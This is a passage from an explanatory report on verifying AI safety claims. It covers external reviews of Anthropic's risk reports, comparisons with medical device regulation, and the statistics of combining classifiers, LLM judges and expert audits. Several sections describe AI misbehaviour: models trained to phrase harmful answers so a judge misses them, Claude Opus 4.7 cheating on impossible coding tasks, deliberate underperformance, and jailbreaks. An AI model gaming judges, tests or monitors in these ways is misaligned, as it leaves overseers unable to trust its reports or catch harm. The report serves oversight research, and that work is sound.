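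A smaller review two weeks earlier had tighter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. The later review, which had far more access, therefore gave the public less of its evidence. This trade-off is likely whenever a company controls publication, because an evaluator who sees only a finished report has little confidential information to reveal.

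### The threshold is met

On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, so it didn't concede that METR was right about July. McCandlish had already promised an analysis of where the company stood, so the timing doesn't prove that METR's review changed Anthropic's mind. The filing was also held to a stricter standard than a voluntary risk report, because investors can sue over false statements in a share offering.

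According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications and did not say what it would do next. This is the weakest point of the process. METR could question the evidence and publish a verdict, but it could not impose conditions or delay a model. Only people who worked for Anthropic or oversaw it could do that.

### Errors that only a reader of the file can find

A harm classifier would not flag the statement "not yet by a factor of 2", because it is misleading only when someone compares it with the private estimate. METR found a similar problem in the February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey about whether Claude could automate research. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A better classifier would not have caught this, because the error was in the argument for safety, not in anything the model wrote.

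In the same review, METR (2026) also criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. Poor support is a problem even when the conclusion is true, because the company may reuse the argument for a stronger model when the conclusion is no longer true.

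Reviewers who question a file can expose a bad inference from the facts in it, but they will usually miss a fault that the people who wrote it haven't noticed. To find one, someone has to inspect the system itself. For example, a gap in Anthropic's weapons filters left contractors' traffic unscreened until April 2026. A filter that isn't running produces no flags, so its records look the same as if nothing dangerous had happened. The February report came out while the gap was still open, and The Next Web considers the gap the most serious disclosure in the August report.

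Reviewers also depend on the company's honesty. METR said that the practices in its first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), would not be robust against a developer trying to game them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the case in the February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was justified in leaving that evidence out.

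### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical AI under the same law as other medical devices. The maker must first state the device's intended use, meaning what it does, which patients it is for and who will use it. The intended use and the risk determine the review route.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one |
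| De Novo classification | The device is new, but its risk is low to moderate | Specified controls give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest risk class | Scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, gives that assurance directly |

FDA staff can ask for more data, limit a device's intended use or refuse to authorize it. A device that needs FDA authorization can't legally go on sale without it.

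IDx-DR, which detects eye disease caused by diabetes, received De Novo authorisation in 2018 and became the first authorised AI system to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image. Its developers enrolled 900 patients at primary care clinics and fixed the pass marks before they saw the results. The system had to catch more than 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. Anthropic has not published a pass mark for its CB-2 exercises.

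Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, which requires much less. A maker can often rely on stored scans and a comparison with an existing product. Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, found that 126 of 130 AI devices had been evaluated only on previously collected data. Such a study can measure how well software reads old images, but not whether doctors make better decisions with it or whether patients live longer. Weaknesses can also pass from one device to the next, because each new device has to match an older one that may have had little testing.

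Software changes more often than a scanner or a pacemaker does, so since 2022 US law has let device makers submit a predetermined change control plan. In it, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result the new version must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without another application. Other changes may need a new review.

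### When the EU requires an outside assessor

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before they go on the market. Whether an outsider must do the check depends on why the Act classifies the system as high-risk.

Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety parts of products, that already need outside assessment under EU product law. This includes most diagnostic software. A notified body (an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products) checks the AI requirements as part of its usual assessment.

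Other systems are high-risk because the Act lists their use, such as screening job applicants, scoring exams or deciding who gets credit. Providers of nearly all these systems can approve their own products, whereas software that reads mammograms needs an outside assessment. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act and signs a declaration. The main exception is biometrics, which includes identifying people remotely and inferring their emotions. A provider of a biometric system needs a notified body unless it has fully applied recognised technical standards, in which case it can choose to assess itself.

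The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the listed uses and August 2, 2027 for products. Work on the technical standards fell behind. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moves the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028.

General-purpose models are outside this scheme. Their developers have separate duties, which they can meet through the code of practice and its external evaluations. If a company builds a diagnostic tool on a general-purpose model, the notified body assesses the tool for its stated medical purpose, but nobody certifies the underlying model for everything else it can do.

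### Verification by outcomes

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening went further than any of these reviews requires, by waiting to see which women developed cancer. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the highest-risk ones.

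Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. The crucial measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Some are tumours that the screening missed, and others grew quickly afterwards.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
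| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The share in the last row is the detection rate, which doctors call sensitivity:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The rate of false alarms did not rise, and interim results had shown a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about two times in five. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The results showed that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse on this measure, which is what the trial was designed to test.

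The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. If the AI group had found the same 338 cancers at screening but still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, rather than from having fewer interval cancers. Finding a tumour early can save a life, but some tumours would never have caused harm, and treating those only hurts the patient. Longer follow-up would help to show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

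Unlike most studies of automated judges, though, the trial does not depend on raters being right. Three radiologists could all wrongly agree that a scan was clear, and a classifier trained on their labels would repeat the mistake. A tumour that appeared a year later would reveal the error.

### What general-purpose models can borrow

Some features of device review would transfer easily. A developer could state its pass marks before testing, as the makers of IDx-DR did, and submit the file to someone with the power to refuse approval. It could also adopt a change plan for its safeguards. For example, before Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August, it could have stated the highest miss rate it would accept on a fixed set of harmful requests. Reviewers could then have approved that limit once and checked each update against it.

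The regulatory concept of intended use applies poorly to general-purpose AI models. A reviewer can test whether mammography software finds cancer in women of screening age, because that is all its maker claims it does. Fable 5 can write software, explain a blood test or plan an experiment, and no trial could cover all its uses. Reviewers can define a narrower claim, such as that the model won't give novices useful help with a known weapon, but approval of that claim would not cover the model's other uses.

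The slow pace of studies is another obstacle. The Swedish trial began enrolling women in 2021 and published its main result almost five years later. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards or replaced the model four times in the five months after its launch. A slow study can still show how a type of system affects people, but the version it tested will have been replaced long before the study ends.

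Outcome trials are even harder when the harm is rare. Interval cancers affected fewer than two women in a thousand, and the trial was too small to confirm a 12% fall. A trial would need about 580,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming one. Catastrophic misuse of AI is far rarer, and no ethical trial could wait for it to happen. Companies can use outcomes to study common harms, such as whether a chatbot's medical advice leads people to delay treatment, but for weapons risks they have to rely on the indirect capability tests that experts run before release.

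Medical reviewers also don't face an opponent. A device that worked in a trial will usually keep working on similar patients with similar equipment, because tumours don't change their appearance in response to new software. An AI safeguard can fail the day after its approval if someone publishes a new jailbreak. Approval of a general-purpose model therefore needs conditions that trigger a new review, such as a successful attack or a new ability, and a reviewer who can act on them after launch.

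## Dividing the work between classifiers and experts

Neither classifiers nor experts catch every safeguard failure, so developers combine the two. Experts write the rules that the classifier applies. The classifier sends doubtful cases to people, and people audit a random sample of the rest. Developers test the classifier again after each change.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

In an escalation scheme, the classifier decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes on the rest. This works only if its mistakes tend to have low confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests this for a judge that picks the better of two answers and escalates uncertain choices to a stronger language model. It measures AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. Random confidence scores would give 0.5. The judge's AUROC was 0.84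 when the two answers matched in style, but 0.76 on harder pairs in which the wrong answer was more elaborately written.

Suppose a judge marks 1,000 answers and gets 100 of them wrong, and people can recheck the 200 least confident verdicts. If the confidence scores are normally distributed among both right and wrong verdicts, the recheck would cover about 65 of the errors when the scores separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.84, and about 51 when the AUROC is 0.76. It would miss the other errors because the judge gave those verdicts higher confidence scores.

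Setting the threshold from the judge's own confidence is also risky. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), one baseline accepted GPT-4's judgement whenever its confidence implied at least 85% agreement with people. On two of the four datasets, agreement fell short of 85% in every run. GPT-4 is an old model, but even with newer ones, developers should set the threshold using cases that people have labelled.

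People also need a rule for what to do with an escalated case. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations. Some wanted to tell the Canadian authorities, others doubted that the case met the standard for doing so, and the company's leadership decided not to report it. OpenAI banned the account but found no credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, its threshold for a referral, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. In February 2026 the police identified the user as the suspect in a shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the lawsuits accuse OpenAI's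 global affairs team of overruling recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies.

The classifier worked, since it flagged the conversations for people to review eight months before the attack, and a better one would not have settled the employees' disagreement. It is harder to judge from one case whether the threshold for a referral was too high, because the public doesn't know how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed whose owners never hurt anyone.

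### Auditing what the classifier passed

Someone has to read cases the classifier did not flag to find the harmful ones it missed. A random sample of unflagged cases gives an unbiased estimate of how many it missed, but is inefficient for finding rare harms. Auditors can improve on this by reading more of the cases that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

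Suppose a classifier passes 100,000 answers, of which 2,000 scored just below the threshold. Reviewers read 500 of those 2,000 and 500 of the other 98,000, which takes about 83 hours at five minutes per answer. They find 10 harmful answers in the first sample and none in the second.

| Group | Answers | Read | Harmful answers found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 500 | 10 | 10 × (2,000 / 500) = 40 |
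| Well below the threshold | 98,000 | 500 | 0 | 0, but possibly as many as 588 |

The 588 comes from the rule of three (3 / 500 × 98,000). Reading answers near the threshold finds misses that developers can learn from, but most of the remaining uncertainty is about answers the classifier confidently passed. An audit that skipped those answers would be cheaper and look more productive, but it could miss most of the harm.

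Auditors should draw the sample from the service's logs, not the classifier's. A sample from the classifier's logs would have missed all the contractor chats that Anthropic's weapons filters never screened.

The auditors also shouldn't see the classifier's verdict. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotations from community discussions by theme, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 of 0.47 against the majority labels of people who had worked unaided, and 0.79 against those of people who had seen the suggestions. The suggestions did not save time. These were crowdworkers on a subjective task, so specialists might be less easily swayed, but hiding the verdict takes almost no effort. Mixing audit cases and flagged cases in one unmarked queue would also stop reviewers from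 guessing which is which.

### Correcting a judge's average with expert labels

A random audit can also correct a judge's overall result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. In a safety test, the judge marks all N answers and experts check a random n of them:

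corrected rate = judge's average on all N answers + average of (expert − judge) on the n checked answers

Each verdict is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The 95% margin of error depends on the variation in both parts:

margin = 1.96 × √(s² / n + v / N)

Here s is the standard deviation of the expert-minus-judge differences, and v is the variance of the judge's verdicts.

Suppose a judge flags 30% of 10,000 answers. Experts check 400 of them, and the average difference is −0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.35:

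corrected rate = 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24

margin = 1.96 × √(0.35² / 400 + (0.30 × 0.70) / 10,000) ≈ 0.035

The estimate is 24%, plus or minus about 3.5 percentage points. If the testers had ignored the judge and found the same 24% from the 400 expert labels alone, the margin would have been:

1.96 × √((0.24 × 0.76) / 400) ≈ 0.042

These figures correspond to about 50 disagreements in the 400 checked answers, 37 of them false alarms by the judge and 13 misses. The judge agrees with the experts about 87% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.68, which many researchers would accept as validation. But a tester who reported only the judge's 30% would give a margin of error of 0.9 points, for a range of 29.1% to 30.9%, which is well above 24%. Having the judge mark more answers would narrow that range without moving it closer to 24%.

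In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns researchers never to run statistical tests directly on raw scores from an LLM judge. For many numerical measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding in Arawjo's simulations was highest when the judge and people agreed almost perfectly, probably because a very consistent judge has little random noise to hide a small systematic bias.

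### Why the gain is modest

The correction reduces the margin from 4.2 points to 3.5. Without a judge, that would have taken about 560 expert labels, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts are equivalent to about 160 extra expert labels. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 differences, so even a million more verdicts would reduce the margin only to about 3.4 points.

The gain is larger when the judge and the experts disagree less often. The table uses 400 expert labels, 10,000 answers and a true rate of 24% throughout, and assumes that false alarms and misses are equally common.

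| Share of answers on which judge and expert disagree | Margin of error | Expert labels needed for the same margin without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.0 points | About 280 |
| 10% | 3.2 points | About 680 |
| 5% | 2.3 points | About 1,270 |
| 1% | 1.3 points | About 4,200 |

In the first row, the judge makes the estimate less precise than the expert labels alone. The break-even point here is about 18% disagreement. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight, which it sets low when the judge is poor, so the result is essentially never worse than with expert labels alone. In the main example, the best weight is about 0.62, which narrows the margin to about 3.1 points.

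If the weight is well chosen and the judge has rated a very large number of answers, using the judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between its verdicts and the experts'. In the example, the reduction is about 48%. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and considers a judge with a value below 0.2 too poor to use.

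*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. Testers of the newest models will often face this limit, because no stronger judge exists.

### When the correction fails

The experts' sample has to be random. Escalated cases can't serve as this sample, because the judge was unsure about them and probably makes more mistakes on them than on the rest. If auditors deliberately read more cases from some groups, they have to weight the results, as in the audit above. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions of the method also assume that earlier results don't influence which cases testers check next.

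*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the judge's predictions must be independent of the labelled data. If developers adjust the judge's prompt until the judge matches the 400 expert labels, the measured difference between the judge and the experts will be too small, and so will the correction.

The margin formula is unreliable for rare harms. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 400 will almost certainly contain none. The judge and the experts may then agree on every checked answer, which makes s zero and the margin tiny, even if the judge would miss every harmful answer. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels, but for rare harms even several hundred may be far too few. The rule of three gives a more realistic limit.

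The method also corrects the judge only towards the experts' standard. The margin of error doesn't account for the possibility that another panel would have labelled the answers differently.

### Reviewers who defer to automated advice

Escalation and audits depend on people to correct the classifier's mistakes, but experiments in medicine suggest that people often adopt an AI system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

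| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those scans right. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures don't show how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

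Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on language models diagnosed six fictional cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group's diagnostic score was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points.

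Other studies found weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts first judged tissue samples alone and then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, the advice changed 67 verdicts, 29 from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong. The paper reports the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7%, but the 560 include cases where the advice was correct, so the rate when it was wrong must be higher. Committing to a verdict first may still have protected the experts. Time pressure did not make right-to-wrong changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

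*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias had used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when domain experts did work that matched their jobs. This is a good reason not to apply results from crowdworkers directly to biologists or security specialists. The mammogram study is an important exception because its participants were specialists doing a familiar task.

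Adding a person to a classifier does not necessarily improve results. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The Swedish screening trial shows that a combination can still work well.

### Making it easier to disagree

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy barely changed. That trade would be bad in a safety review, where a miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm. A review form should therefore not require more work to overrule the classifier than to confirm it.

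A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference, although it was small (£0.75). People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

Warnings can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on evaluations by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings may have helped by pointing to the errors rather than by making physicians more careful. If all the models made the same mistake, the light would be green and physicians would be more likely to accept the mistake.

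Guo and colleagues suggest showing reviewers relevant information that the automated recommendation does not reflect. For example, a safety reviewer might see earlier conversations from the same account instead of an explanation of why the classifier flagged the latest one.

### Tired reviewers

People become less alert and less accurate as they work through a long series of cases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) therefore proposes changing the division of work during a shift. A fresh expert would get the hard cases, and the AI would take over some of them once the expert is exhausted.

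Escalating more cases to reviewers can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 cases and then gets steadily worse. When the system escalated 64% of an AI agent's proposed actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When it escalated everything, 57% did. These results follow from the assumed rate of fatigue, so a company would need measurements of real reviewers to decide how many cases to send to each one.

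When false alarms in a safety queue greatly outnumber real ones, a tired reviewer may start dismissing every flag instead of deferring to the classifier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, having them regularly work without AI, and tracking how their acceptance rates change with fatigue. Operators could also measure reviewers' accuracy directly by planting cases with known answers in the queue.

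### Experts as authors of the rules

Experts can influence far more decisions by writing rules than by reviewing individual cases. If a biologist adds a line to a classifier's constitution, the classifier can apply it to millions of exchanges. A mistake in that line spreads just as widely, and escalating uncertain cases to experts won't reveal it if the classifier applies the bad rule with confidence.

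A good rule can also be misapplied. In a study by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the task's written rules, even though those rules appeared on every screen. A classifier may apply rules better or worse than these participants did, so the experts who write a rule should also check the decisions the classifier makes with it.

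*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) followed a sensible order in developing and testing a judge that detects lies. Two people labelled 30 dialogues for developing the judge's instructions. After the researchers fixed the instructions, the same people labelled 30 more without seeing the judge's verdicts. A candidate judge had to reach a kappa of 0.70 on both sets, and at most 15% of the lies it reported could be false alarms. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed. The weakness is the small sample size, because a judge that matched people on 27 of 30 dialogues could have a true agreement rate anywhere from about 74% to 97%.

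### Checking again after each change

A correction measured on one model does not carry over to the next. In the worked example, the judge flagged 30% of answers, and the correction lowered this by 6 points to 24%. Suppose the judge flags 25% of a new model's answers. A developer who reuses the old correction would report 19%, an apparent improvement. But the judge may miss more of the new model's harmful answers, and a new expert sample might give a correction of +2 points. The true rate would then be about 27%, higher than the first model's 24%.

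Which evidence a developer can reuse depends on what has changed.

| Change | Evidence that is still useful | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier or judge | Expert labels on stored cases | Run it on those cases, plus some that its developers have never seen |
| New model | The written policy | Have experts label a random sample of the new model's answers |
| New policy | The stored cases, without their labels | Relabel the cases that the new rules affect |
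| New users or new attacks | Error rates on the old kinds of traffic | Audit a sample of current traffic and repeat the red teaming |

*JEV-as-a-Judge* puts the price of judging with GPT-6 at low reasoning effort at about $12 per 1,000 verdicts. Judging 10,000 answers therefore costs about $120, which the developer pays again for every new version of a model. The 400 expert checks would take about 33 hours at five minutes each, so expert time is the main obstacle to frequent re-validation. A developer who skips re-validation can still publish a new score for every release, but readers won't know how far the judge's errors have shifted.

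### The automation collapse argument

A judge is more likely to miss harmful answers when developers use its score as a training target. Suppose a model gives 1,000 harmful answers in a test and the judge catches 900. The developers then train the model until the judge flags only 90. The training may have removed 810 harmful answers, leaving 190. Or it may have removed only 510 and taught the model to phrase another 300 so that the judge misses them, leaving 490. The judge flags 90 answers in both cases, but its detection rate has fallen from 90% to 47% in the first and to 18% in the second.

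*Automation collapse*, an essay from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a general argument about this problem. It concerns plans to have AI systems do safety research, and distinguishes three levels of automation:

1. People design a safety method, and AI fills in the details.
2. AI designs the method, and people check only the results of tests.
3. AI designs the method, and people check both the results and the reasoning behind it.

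The essay argues that the second level doesn't spare people the work of understanding the method, although it seems to. Good test results justify confidence only if people have reason to believe that an unsafe system would have failed the tests, even after an AI had searched for ways to pass them. That reason has to cover the AI researcher, the environment it works in and the tests. Anyone who can supply it has in effect written a safety method, so the second level amounts to the first. The third level avoids this problem, but people then have to judge difficult arguments written by AI.

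One reader objected that the third level might collapse in the same way, since people also need a reason to trust their own judgment of those arguments. The safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed little about research proposals, which gives the objection some support.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner partly test whether optimising an automated metric makes models safer. For ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, AI agents devised training methods to improve models' scores on several public safety benchmarks at once. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, largely preserved the models' general abilities, and generalised. The gains should not have generalised if the agents had only learned to exploit quirks of the benchmarks. Optimising an automated metric can therefore produce real improvements even if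 nobody fully understands the method.

This suggests that the necessary understanding can be quite modest when people can observe a failure directly, although people still had to choose benchmarks that captured the failures. It does not refute the essay, which is about what justifies confidence and accepts that AI-designed methods may be good. In the example above, experts could read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed after training. They would find about four times as many harmful answers in the second case as in the first. They would need to recognise a disguised harmful answer, but they would not need to know anything about how the training worked.

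In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith makes a similar distinction and is most optimistic about automating research that people can check with experiments or formal methods. Carlsmith hopes this research will help automate the rest.

The argument is much stronger for failures that people can't safely observe, such as a model turning against its developers only when it has a chance to succeed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that training AI on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. Developers could detect that cheating because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they have no comparable way to check an overall judgment that a model is safe.

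Bowkis and colleagues also worry about combining results from tests that share a flaw. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests were independent, it would pass all five about one time in 100,000. But if half of that 10% came from a single flaw common to all the tests, it would pass all five about one time in 20. Running more tests of the same kind would barely help, so someone has to understand the tests well enough to notice what they have in common.

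### Matching evidence to questions

The table applies these limits to the four questions contained in the claim that a system is "safe".

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Evidence that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Is this output harmful? | A classifier's verdict, if experts have measured its errors on similar cases; an expert's own check when harm depends on technical accuracy | The classifier's confidence; agreement among people who can't tell whether the content would work |
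| What can the model do? | Expert-run tasks, uplift trials and laboratory results, using a version without safeguards | Refusal rates and flag rates; low scores that may reflect refusals or deliberate underperformance |
| Will the safeguards hold? | Attacks by skilled testers who adapt and have enough time and access; random audits of unflagged traffic for misses in ordinary use | High scores on known attacks; a low flag rate; failed attempts by weaker testers |
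| Should the system be released? | A review of the evidence on the other three questions, against limits set in advance, by people who can refuse | Any single score; a judge's average without an expert-checked sample; a developer's unaudited summary |
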